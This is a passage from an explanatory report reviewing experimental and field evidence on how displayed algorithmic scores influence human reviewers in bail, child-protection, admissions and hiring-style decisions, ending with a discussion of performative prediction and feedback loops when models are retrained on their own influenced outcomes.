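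The experts worked under time pressure on half the images. This did not make reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the influence of the AI's figure. More experienced participants relied on the figure less. This 2026 experiment supports, among specialists, the older finding that a displayed number pulls people's estimates toward it. It also complicates the common view that hurried people simply make the error more often. For a recruiter with 30 seconds for each CV, the worry is more about how large an error a bad score causes than how often it causes one.

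### When a score crowds out other goals

A person can make a better prediction and still make a worse decision. Earlier experiments compared decisions made with and without a score, but a change in decisions could have meant either that the score changed how risky people thought a case was or that it changed how much they cared about risk. To separate these effects, Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, compared how often people detained a defendant or refused a loan at the same level of perceived risk, with and without a score. The 2,140 participants were again crowdworkers.

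In the loan setting, which concerned government loans for home improvements, participants who saw scores became more cautious at every level of perceived risk. If two people both believed that an applicant had a 20% chance of defaulting, the one who had seen a score was more likely to turn the applicant down. This reduced the aid granted by 8.3%, in a programme whose aims included helping low-income applicants. In the bail setting, scores made participants respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

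The loan result applies fairly well to screening because it involves applicants and a decision with more than one goal. It applies less directly to approval probabilities, because a default score measures one consideration, while an approval score summarises decisions in which past reviewers had already weighed several. Showing approval scores could therefore shift reviewers' attention towards what the office usually does. If a university decided to admit more students from poor schools, for example, its scores would still reflect the old priorities, and low scores would nudge reviewers back towards them. This is an inference from how people treat other scores, since none of the experiments described here displayed approval odds.

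### Recording a judgment first

One remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the score. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) tested this with 531 crowdworkers, who estimated the chance that offenders from Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. For 25 offenders, about half the participants saw the score together with the offender's profile. The rest gave a provisional answer before seeing the score and could then revise it.

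Participants who saw the score immediately gave final estimates further from it than those who answered first, the opposite of what we would expect if an immediate score anchored people more strongly. Their estimates were 16.1 percentage points from the score on average. Those who answered first began 18.8 points away and finished 13.3 points away, with an average weight on advice of 0.37. The two groups' yes-or-no predictions were about equally accurate, at 57.4% and 57.6%.

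Fogliato and colleagues describe this as an absence of anchoring, which seems to contradict Vaccaro, but the two experiments varied different things. Vaccaro changed the number and found that people's answers changed with it, while Fogliato and colleagues changed when the number appeared and found that a delay did not weaken its influence. People who had written down a first answer also reported revising their estimates more often, in 59% of cases against 36%. Perhaps a second answer box suggests that a revision is expected, or a written first answer makes people more aware of how much they have changed their estimate.

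In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, by contrast, bail predictions were most accurate when participants made their own before seeing the algorithm's. The other experiment found no benefit from this order, but neither found that it made predictions less accurate. Whether or not accuracy improves, the office gains a record of the reviewer's first estimate, which it needs to calculate weight on advice or find out whether she changed her mind.

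Recording a judgment before seeing the score takes time. Participants who answered twice needed an average of 14.9 minutes for all 40 offenders, against 11.4 minutes for the others. The difference would be larger in an office, because reviewers have to read the file to make an honest first judgment and so can't use the score to skip that reading. That may be acceptable for a university's final round of admissions, but a recruiter with 500 CVs uses scores to avoid reading them all.

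Reviewers may also stop taking the first answer seriously. Fogliato and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, but in the group that answered twice, they counted only the revised answer. They did not tell participants this, so that people would put equal effort into both answers. An office could hardly keep that secret from its staff, and a reviewer in a hurry could type 50% into every box to get to the score.

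Even sincere first judgments may become less independent over time. Noti and Chen had some participants estimate the bail risk of 50 defendants, giving their own figure for each before seeing the algorithm's. Their first estimates came to resemble the algorithm's. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, and these participants almost stopped predicting it too, even though people who never saw a score predicted zero 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did.

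### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen propose showing the score less often. They trained a second model to determine when to display it, based on the case, the algorithm's prediction and the participant's own first estimate. This model showed the score only when it predicted that the algorithm would be more accurate than the participant, which was 37% of the time. Its choice to show or withhold the score was correct in 74% of cases.

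The experiment had 1,096 crowdworkers in five groups. It measured accuracy as 1 minus the square of the prediction error, which penalizes large errors disproportionately. For example, a participant who gives a 30% risk to a defendant who then follows his bail terms has an error of 0.3 and scores 0.91.

| When participants saw the score | Accuracy | Low-risk people wrongly classed as high-risk | High-risk people wrongly classed as low-risk | Weight on advice |
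|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% | n/a |
| Always, after a first estimate | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% | 0.32 |
| At random | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% | 0.77 |
| When the display model expected it to help | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% | 0.81 |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% | 0.79 |

Participants were slightly more accurate with selective display than with constant display, but their mix of errors changed. They wrongly classed far fewer people as high-risk and missed more of those who went on to break their terms. A lender with the same pattern would turn away fewer good borrowers and accept more bad ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does.

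The last column of the table is less encouraging. Participants gave a rare score more than twice the weight of a constant one, and within the random group, those who saw it less often followed it more closely. But they gave it almost the same weight whether it appeared at random or only when it was better than their own estimate, which counts as over-reliance. If people move most of the way toward a rare score, a wrong one will do more harm than a wrong score among many that they partly ignore. Noti and Chen caution that their design cannot show why participants responded more strongly when scores were scarce.

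Approval odds also lack the outcome data this method needs. The display model learned from 6,250 earlier predictions about defendants whose behaviour on bail was on record, so its training data showed when the algorithm had been right and the person wrong. The records of an office that predicts its own approvals can show when a reviewer departs from the office's habits but not when she is mistaken. Selective display makes more sense for scores that predict repayment or job performance, although the office still learns the outcome only for people it approved.

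### Bands, ranges, reasons and warnings

The form of a score affects which of a reviewer's judgments it moves. Fogliato and colleagues showed participants a probability and asked for both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. The probabilities shifted substantially towards the score. The yes-or-no answers changed in only 10% of cases, and agreement with the algorithm's own yes-or-no prediction rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. They suggest that participants might have switched more often if they had seen the algorithm's verdict as well. A band labelled "likely refusal" is close to a verdict, so it may affect decisions more than a percentage would. (An explicit recommendation may also give a reviewer cover if the decision turns out badly.)

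One weakness of percentages is that people do not translate them into decisions consistently. Participants predicted a rearrest in about a quarter of the cases where they had put the chance below 50%, and most had no fixed threshold. In the example office, two reviewers could both accept that an applicant has a 30% chance and still treat her file differently. Bands agreed in advance would at least make clear what the office considers low.

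Bands lose detail, as New York City's orange bars do, and exaggerate the difference between scores just either side of a cutoff. This can harm some groups more than others. Green and Chen cite an analysis of Broward County in which judges penalised Black defendants more harshly than white defendants for crossing into a higher risk category.

Coarse categories can lose information before any reviewer sees them. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested language models that judged CVs against job descriptions. When the researchers added or removed three relevant qualifications, scores from 0 to 100 changed most, graded categories changed less, and pass-or-fail verdicts changed least. This suggests that an applicant could gain three qualifications and stay in the same band, but no human reviewers took part, so the comparison does not show which format leads to better decisions. Reviewers might not use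 the extra detail anyway. Eiermann and colleagues found that the Douglas County caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the scale and paid attention to extreme ones.

A range would show the uncertainty better than either format. If two equally accurate models would give an applicant 18% and 45%, the screen could show both figures, and the reviewer would have good reason to rely on the file. But she might anchor on the midpoint, or dismiss the range as too wide to be useful. The experiments discussed here mostly used single figures, so the case for ranges is largely theoretical. Any test should measure decisions as well as estimates, since Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of uncertainty displays in which people who judged probabilities badly still made good decisions.

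Giving reviewers the reasons for a low score may not help them tell when it is wrong. In the evidence that Green and Chen reviewed in 2019, people did no better with simple models that they could inspect than with opaque ones, and varying the explanations did not change their accuracy. One possible problem is that reasons describe only what the model used, so a reviewer would not learn from them that the example office's system has no record of references. A short note on what the score leaves out might help more, though it would need testing.

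Warnings are easy to add but seem to have little effect. In Vaccaro's experiment with genuine scores, a third group saw the score and a notice that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk. The notice's wording followed language the Wisconsin Supreme Court had recommended. This group was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who saw the score without the notice, but the difference was not significant. The notice did not significantly change the racial pattern either.

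### From crowdworkers to an office

Most of these participants did a task very unlike a reviewer's job. Fogliato and colleagues recorded a median of 10 seconds for each assessment, and about 900 of the 1,438 people who tried their survey failed an attention check. Participants read a paragraph rather than a file, and most of what they read was already in the model's data. The score was also better at the task than they were, so moving towards it was usually wise. A reviewer who knows her office and has read the references may have good reasons to keep her own estimate, so giving advice as much weight as participants did could be harmful at work even if it was reasonable in the experiment.

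The participants were also making predictions, whereas officials make decisions. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two using Pennsylvania's court records. Judges imprisoned 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups were rearrested at almost the same rates (47% and 45%). The judges were responding to the seriousness of the charge, which a prediction task leaves out. Similarly, a scholarship committee may fund a student who is less likely to graduate because she needs the money more.

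Professionals may still be prone to these effects. Green and Chen note that judges show many of the same biases as lay people, and that some studies have found stronger framing effects among financial professionals. In the pathology experiment, however, experience reduced dependence on the AI. It is reasonable to expect these effects to run in the same direction in an office, but there is little basis for expecting them to be the same size.

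Short experiments also miss what happens when someone uses a score every day. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and finds that only 51 considered that people's behaviour might change as they got used to it. The paper separates several effects that a single average would combine. Suppose reviewers reach the right decision on 70% of files without a score and on 78% when they first receive one. After six months of daily use, their accuracy falls to 73% because they have stopped checking. The immediate effect is 8 points, the habituation effect is −5, and the overall effect after six months is 3. If the office then removes the score and accuracy falls to 66%, reviewers have lost 4 points of skill compared with colleagues who never had it.

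A short trial would report the 8 points. A longer trial can also mislead if it shows each reviewer the score on a random half of her files, a common design. By the sixth month she is only half as used to the score as she would be in normal service. Her unaided judgment may have slipped too, so a comparison with her files without a score would make the score look more helpful than it is. Reviewers can also improve, for instance by learning which kinds of case the model gets wrong. Wang and Baiocchi's results come from theory and simulation, so they show how a trial can mislead but not whether real reviewers get better or worse.

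One recommended design gives some reviewers the score throughout, gives others no score, and has the rest start or stop using it on staggered dates. The staggered starts show whether reviewers habituate to the score, and the staggered stops show whether they have gained or lost skill. This design requires many reviewers. A small office would estimate the overall effect more precisely by comparing only people who always see the score with people who never do, but it would not learn whether its reviewers could still manage without it.

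## What happened when professionals were shown scores at work

Crowdworkers who see a score move their estimates towards it, but they know little about the cases and their answers affect nobody. Other researchers have studied scores in real workplaces, including a university admissions office, a bail court and several American child-protection departments. Only the admissions office handled applications. The other scores estimated the risk of a bad outcome, so applying those results to approval odds takes some care.

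### Two scores for the same applicant

Researchers can test whether a score influences reviewers by varying the score while the file stays the same. Inventing scores in a real admissions round would be unethical because it would knowingly mislead staff. Lee and colleagues instead used predictive multiplicity, which means that models of similar accuracy can score the same person differently. For each of 19,545 applicants, they randomly chose which of two such models' deciles the admissions officers saw. The officers did not know which model had produced it. The two deciles differed for 14,305 applicants, by about two on average, so chance determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower one.

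For those applicants, the researchers estimated what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

sensitivity = admission rate when officers see the higher score − admission rate when they see the lower score

The estimate was +0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +1.1 points. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment did not detect an effect.

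An effect of one percentage point could matter here because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score. A gain of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter, while a loss of 0.2 points would reduce them by about 6%. If the same proportions held in the example office, showing the higher of two scores might change an applicant's 30% chance to anywhere from 28% to 38%. Lee and colleagues describe decisions as largely invariant to the score. A safer conclusion is that they ruled out a large effect in percentage points but not a sizeable relative one.

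If officers were following the scores, larger differences between the two deciles should have had larger effects. The results are much less orderly:

| Difference between the two deciles | Applicants | Change in admission rate when officers saw the higher one (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
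| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

(These figures combine the published admission rates for both directions of disagreement. The published effects for one direction have their signs reversed.) The result for a difference of three deciles would look important by itself. But the result for five deciles is in the opposite direction, and it depends on only about 12 admissions. This looks more like noise than a consistent shift towards the score.

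Most of the disagreements concerned applicants who had little chance under either score, so the researchers looked separately at 3,561 applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The university admitted about 9% of this group when officers saw the lower score. The published rates imply that showing officers the higher score raised admissions by about half a percentage point, with a standard error of about one point. (The paper reports an average effect of minus half a point, but the sign appears to be wrong.) An effect of two points could easily have gone undetected.

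The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it but treated a difference of one or two deciles as unimportant. The results fit either explanation. The experiment also cannot show what would have happened without scores, because officers saw one for every applicant. For example, if scores led officers to skim every file in the bottom half, they would have done so whichever model supplied the score, and comparing the models would not have revealed it.

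### With a score and without one

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, compared decisions made with and without a score in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random set of households, they could consult a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Children who were reported again stayed in the same group, so researchers could follow what happened to families in each group.

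Grimon and Mills also had an unusually good measure of whether decisions improved. They used statewide hospital records to build a harm index from six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. The evidence for that fall is weaker (p = 0.068), with a 95% interval from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase.

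The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often, so the improvement did not come from following the score. They seem to have become better at telling which children needed a visit for reasons the score did not capture. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% otherwise. Children whom the teams chose not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm later, although that difference was less certain.

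Grimon and Mills suggest that the score, which was based on past records but not the new report, saved teams from searching through a family's history, so they could think harder about the report. The teams' notes offer some support for this explanation. They were 4.3 percentage points more likely to include words about time and change, such as "prior" and "new", when the score was available. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases. When staff tried to open a score but found it temporarily unavailable, the children's outcomes resembled those in the comparison group. Still, the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number would have prompted a closer look at the family's history.

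The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. Even under assumptions that favoured this rule, it did not clearly outperform teams that could see the score and disregard it. The rule would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. In the trial, the score seemed to reduce investigations of low-scoring Black children, who had previously been investigated at much higher rates than other low-scoring children. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

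The trial is encouraging but needs repeating. The researchers specified the six hospital measures in advance, but not the index that combined them, and they detected no change in repeat reports or removals from home. Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, also co-leads the wider research programme that includes the trial.

A second randomised trial found that decisions did move in the direction of the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Giving supervisors a score along with the usual records increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.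 Reports measure safety less directly than injuries do, partly because a child in foster care has left the household that prompted the first report.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how a score can change individual decisions without changing the total. The Public Safety Assessment rates an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. A judge received the assessment and recommendation for a random selection of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 hearings where it was withheld and 75.5% of the 948 where it was provided, an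 increase of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0.

The judge required cash bail in about 25% of hearings, whether or not the judge saw the formula's recommendation. But showing the recommendation reduced the use of cash bail from 15% to 11% when the formula recommended a signature bond, and increased it from 43% to 52% when the formula recommended cash. An organisation that monitored only its overall approval rate could miss offsetting changes like these.

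It is harder to tell whether these changes were improvements, because the court never learns how someone who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem because both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would behave well on a signature bond, though nobody knows what it is. If the judge releases 60 such people per 100 hearings without the recommendation and 63 with it, then three fewer people per 100 have faced cash bail unnecessarily. The same reasoning applies to people who go on to offend. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following it in every case would generally have made decisions less accurate, mainly by requiring cash from more people who would have behaved well without it. These findings come from interim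 data, and Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge.

The effects of a score may also fade. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county in the western United States whose software could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score seemed to make teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, with little change for high-risk ones. The effect weakened over time, even though teams appeared to consult the score more often.

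This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial. Morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different reports. The morning teams investigated 48% of theirs and the afternoon teams 37%, a difference in the opposite direction from the reported effect. The researchers also couldn't compare the two sessions before the score was introduced, because the timestamps were unreliable. The main regressions used only 6,845 of about 130,000 observations.

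If the effect did fade, staff may have stopped taking the score seriously or learned to anticipate it. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges also used risk scores less over time. Withdrawing the score from some teams, as Wang and Baiocchi recommend, would show whether staff had learned anything lasting.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

Trials show how decisions change but not what people say when a score surprises them. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. They found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Teams could see a score for only some of the 207 reports, so calculating how often scores changed decisions would require the number of reports with visible scores.

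The caseworkers discussed each report before they looked at the score. When the score matched their initial view, they usually acknowledged it and moved on. When it differed, they looked for reasons it might be wrong. One caseworker who was surprised by a score said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." Others said that the model gave too much weight to old allegations or lacked information about a recent divorce.

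Some objections to the scores were sound. The model did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect an injury that a child had just suffered. Other objections were guesses. For example, caseworkers sometimes assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the model did not use criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that supported the team's decision.

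Resisting a score is not necessarily good judgment, because a team that explains away every surprising score will ignore correct warnings as well as false ones. A score that agrees with a mistaken first impression could also do harm by ending the discussion early, and a count of changed decisions would not show this.

The two decisions that changed both moved towards investigation. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to reconsider ambiguous evidence of physical abuse. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to contact colleagues who were looking into the family. Caseworkers may worry more about overlooking a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit, in which case high scores would affect them more than low ones.

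The transcripts also suggest that a common remedy for misleading scores, putting a probability on the screen, may not be enough to stop someone from reading "20 out of 20" as near certainty. The Douglas County screen showed the predicted rate of removal at every score, but caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20. Grimon and Mills report the same behaviour in their county. The Douglas County teams also did not agree on what level of risk should lead to an investigation, which helps explain why one caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number".

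The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. Staff who were more used to the scores, or who thought nobody was watching, might have behaved differently.

### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see whether staff could recognise incorrect scores. Some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the county's screening tool calculated scores from incomplete family histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen.

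At the time, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home produced a "mandatory screen-in" label. Staff could dismiss a labelled report only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all labelled reports but 57% of those labelled by mistake, which suggests that staff could sometimes tell when the label was wrong.

They were also good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff did take the tool into account. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71% of the reports that met the threshold for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

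De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff recognised many errors because they could still open the original records. The call screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People who had always worked with a score might be less able to notice that one was wrong.

We can't tell from the study exactly how much harm staff prevented. A "correct" score here is the one the model would have produced from correct data, and it could still be wrong about a child's danger. Some of the 57% may have needed an investigation for other reasons, while others may have received one only because of the label. Except at the top of the scale, staff were worse at recognising scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

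Reviewers of job applications could correct similar errors if they read the CV. But if they don't open CVs with low scores, they can't notice when the software has missed a qualification.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show why their results differ. But they suggest some conditions under which scores have more influence.

| Study | Who decided | What the score predicted | Did decisions move towards the score? |
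|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Admission to the university | No detectable movement |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five | Removal from home | No, but the choice of cases improved |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | Child-protection risk | Yes, for the highest-risk children |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | One judge | Missed court dates and new crimes | Yes, slightly |
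| Haim and Vaithianathan | Teams of up to four | Removal from home | Slightly, for low-risk reports |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Teams | Removal from home | Rarely |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call screeners and supervisors | Removal from home or another report | Yes, but less when the score was wrong |

The information available to reviewers probably matters a great deal. The admissions officers could read recommendation letters that the models had not used, and the child-protection teams knew about the latest allegation, so both had good reasons to depart from a score. A reviewer who saw only a summary of the data the model had already used would have less reason to depart from the score and less chance of finding an error.

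The form of the output may matter as much as its accuracy. The Dane County judge saw a recommendation to take one of two actions, and Allegheny staff saw a label with an instruction to investigate. Decisions moved towards the output in both places. The Colorado teams had to decide for themselves what a score of 14 meant for an investigation, and they did not follow the score. Haim and Vaithianathan found a small additional effect when a risk category changed from orange to red, but not at most other category boundaries. Default recommendations can also have uneven effects. Lee and colleagues cite research on Kentucky bail decisions in which judges departed from the default more harshly for Black defendants.

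Team discussion could also limit a score's influence, since one member may know something the others have missed. Grimon and Mills found signs that larger teams used the score more equitably, but team size depended on the day rather than on random assignment. None of these studies directly compares groups with individuals.

The most important gap in the evidence for recruitment is how time pressure affects reviewers. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including nearly three minutes discussing it before they consulted any score. Few recruiters spend that long on a CV, and these results don't establish that a recruiter with 30 seconds would be as able to resist a bad score.

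### Why laboratory effects look larger

Laboratory experiments often measure estimates, whereas workplace studies mostly measure decisions. A score can change an estimate without changing the decision. If an admissions officer thinks an applicant has a 10% chance of belonging in the class, a higher score might raise her estimate to 15%. She would still reject him, so a study of admissions decisions would record no effect.

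Fogliato and colleagues found this difference within a single experiment, where the score moved crowdworkers' probability estimates much more than their yes-or-no predictions. Failing to detect an effect on admissions therefore does not show that professionals are immune to anchoring.

Crowdworkers and professionals differ less when both have to choose between two options. Seeing the score raised the crowdworkers' agreement with the algorithm's yes-or-no prediction by 3.7 percentage points, and seeing the recommendation raised the Dane County judge's agreement with it by 5.6 points. The comparison is imperfect because only the judge saw an explicit recommendation. Even so, it gives little reason to think that professional experience removes a score's influence.

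Professionals appeared better at recognising bad scores. Green and Chen's crowdworkers did not adjust their reliance to the score's accuracy, while the Allegheny staff departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. Experience may explain some of this difference, as may the staff's access to the original records. The crowdworkers read only short descriptions, and even an expert would have struggled to find an error from those.

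Studies in working offices can also find benefits that short experiments miss. If a score saves a team from searching through old records, its members can spend more time on the current case, whereas a crowdworker who has only one paragraph to read has nothing else to investigate. The Colorado trial found signs of this benefit even though the teams did not follow the scores more closely.

### What carries over to approval odds

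Of these studies, only the admissions experiment tested a score that predicted approval. The others are better evidence of how professionals respond to scores than of whether seeing approval odds would improve their decisions.

Like approval odds, the child-protection scores partly predict what officials will do, because removal from home is an official decision. But removal comes after an investigation has produced more evidence, whereas approval odds predict the decision the reviewer is about to make, usually from files much like the one in front of her. An experienced reviewer may therefore learn less from approval odds than the Colorado teams learned from a summary of hundreds of old records.

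New reviewers might learn more from approval odds, which would show them how colleagues usually treat similar applications. This could make decisions more consistent, but it could also discourage reviewers from questioning bad habits. The studies here did not compare new and experienced reviewers in an approval system, so both possibilities are untested.

The consequences of mistakes could also affect which scores have the most influence. A caseworker who fears missing a child in danger may react strongly to a high risk score, while a loan officer who fears approving a bad loan may react more strongly to low approval odds than to high ones. The average effect could be near zero even if officers followed low scores and mostly ignored high ones.

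An office can test its own reviewers by showing scores for a random half of its files. If the example office did this with a year's 1,000 applications, its estimate of the effect on the overall approval rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large change but not a modest one. The overall rate might not change anyway, because the office has only 200 places to fill. It should compare approval rates with and without scores shown, separately for high-scoring and low-scoring files. To find out whether any change was an improvement, it would also need evidence beyond its own approvals, such as whether borrowers repaid or employees did their jobs well.

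## Can a displayed prediction make itself true?

Approval odds predict a reviewer's decision, so showing them to her may influence the outcome they predict. If she approves 30% of the applicants marked 30%, the system may have predicted her decisions well, or she may have followed the score. The records look the same either way. Bail scores have some of this problem too, but they can at least be compared with an event separate from the judge's decision, such as a missed court date.

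### How a wrong score fades

Suppose that reviewers who saw no scores would approve 40% of the applicants in each of two equally good groups, A and B. The system wrongly shows 30% for everyone in group A and 50% for everyone in group B. If reviewers give the score a weight of 0.4, they move 40% of the way from their own judgment towards it:

Group A: 40 + 0.4 × (30 − 40) = 36% approved

Group B: 40 + 0.4 × (50 − 40) = 44% approved

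The score has created an 8-point gap between equally good groups, and it also looks more accurate than it is. It is wrong by 10 points for each group, but comparing it with the new decisions would show an error of only 6 points. That apparent error would fall to 1 point at a weight of 0.9 and to zero at a weight of 1, where the system would seem perfectly calibrated.

If the office now retrains the system on these decisions alone, the new version shows 36% and 44%. Reviewers again move 40% of the way towards the scores, so they approve 38.4% and 41.6%, and the next version shows a gap of 3.2 points. Each round multiplies the gap by the weight reviewers give the scores, which is 0.4 here. With a weight of 0.9, the gap would take seven rounds to halve, and with a weight of 1 it would never shrink.

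This calculation assumes that reviewers give every score the same weight, that approvals change as much as reviewers' estimates do, and that there are enough similar applicants each year that chance doesn't matter. The second assumption probably exaggerates the effect, since experiments have found that scores change people's estimates more than their decisions. Where reviewers read the files, an error that depends only on their deference to the score should therefore fade within a few rounds.

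The calculation also assumes that reviewers' unaided judgment stays at 40%, which is less certain. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people's first estimates came to resemble the algorithm's. If the reviewers here got so used to approving 36% and 44% that they would do so without seeing a score, the retrained system would show those same rates, the reviewers would agree with it, and the 8-point gap would be permanent.

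### How old records and automatic rejection keep it alive

Most offices would keep their old records when they retrained. Suppose the wrong figures came from one year of decisions by reviewers who have since left, and each later year adds the same number of cases. The table gives the gap between the two groups' displayed scores, in percentage points.

| Weight | Training data | At first | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
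|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Latest year only | 20 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | All years so far | 20 | 14 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | Half original year, half latest | 20 | 14 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | Latest year only | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| 1 | Latest year only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Keeping every year's records makes the error fade far more slowly. If the original year always makes up half of the training data, the displayed gap settles at 12.5 points and the approval gap at 5 points, even though the current reviewers would all treat the groups the same without the score.

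The problem is worse if the office automatically rejects every application with a score below 35% without reading it, because nobody in group A gets in. If the office records these as ordinary rejections, the retrained system shows 0% for group A, and the following year's decisions confirm it. If the office leaves unread files out of the training data, it has no new evidence about group A, and the group's score stays at 30%. Meanwhile, group B's score gradually falls to the correct 40%. The error would persist even if reviewers were completely independent on every file they read.

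### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this kind of feedback. A prediction is performative, in their terms, when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank might charge a borrower a high interest rate because its model predicts default, and the high rate then makes default more likely.

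Their central idea is the stable point. A model is performatively stable if no other model of the same type would fit better on the data that result from using it. In symbols, the settings θ* are stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ*)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a prediction error, Z is a case with its outcome, and D(θ*) is the distribution of cases that arises when the organisation uses the model with settings θ*. Retraining a stable model on its own results does not change it. In the two-group example, 40% for both groups is the only stable pair of scores when the weight is below 1. When the weight is 1, every pair is stable, including the wrong one.

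Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point when the penalty function is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data do not change too much when the model changes. Each round shrinks the remaining distance to that point by at least a fixed factor. In our example, that factor is the weight if the penalty is the squared error. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, if reviewers approved everyone shown odds below 50% and rejected everyone else, the retrained system would alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

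A stable point can also exaggerate a real difference, as one of the paper's examples, a biased coin, shows. In an office version of that example, suppose reviewers would approve 60% of one group and 40% of another without a score. When they see a score, they treat it as extra evidence, so an applicant's chance of approval rises by 0.3 points for each point the score is above 50% and falls by 0.3 points for each point below. Showing accurate scores of 60% and 40% then changes the approval rates to 63% and 37%. Retraining settles at about 64.3% and 35.7%, where the displayed scores match the decisions exactly but the difference between the groups has grown from 20 points to nearly 29.

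The scores with the smallest average squared error in this example would be 75% and 25%. Reviewers would approve 67.5% and 32.5%, so these scores are badly calibrated, but they push decisions towards the extremes, where decisions are easier to predict. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), calls this steering, as distinct from learning. If the office rewards a developer only for accuracy after launch, the developer has a reason to steer. The survey also compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at a stable point never give a reason to change the model.

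Later work gives even less reason to rely on calibration. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that developers can efficiently find predictions that influence outcomes and still match them, both overall and within many subgroups. But he shows that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if the system shows everyone 20% and reviewers follow it completely, they approve a random fifth of every group, so the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing between applicants.

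For approval odds, the most important comparison is with decisions made without a score. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the 2020 framework leaves this case out, since it compares only models that are in use. The framework therefore cannot express the effect of introducing a score.

### When the person scored sees the score

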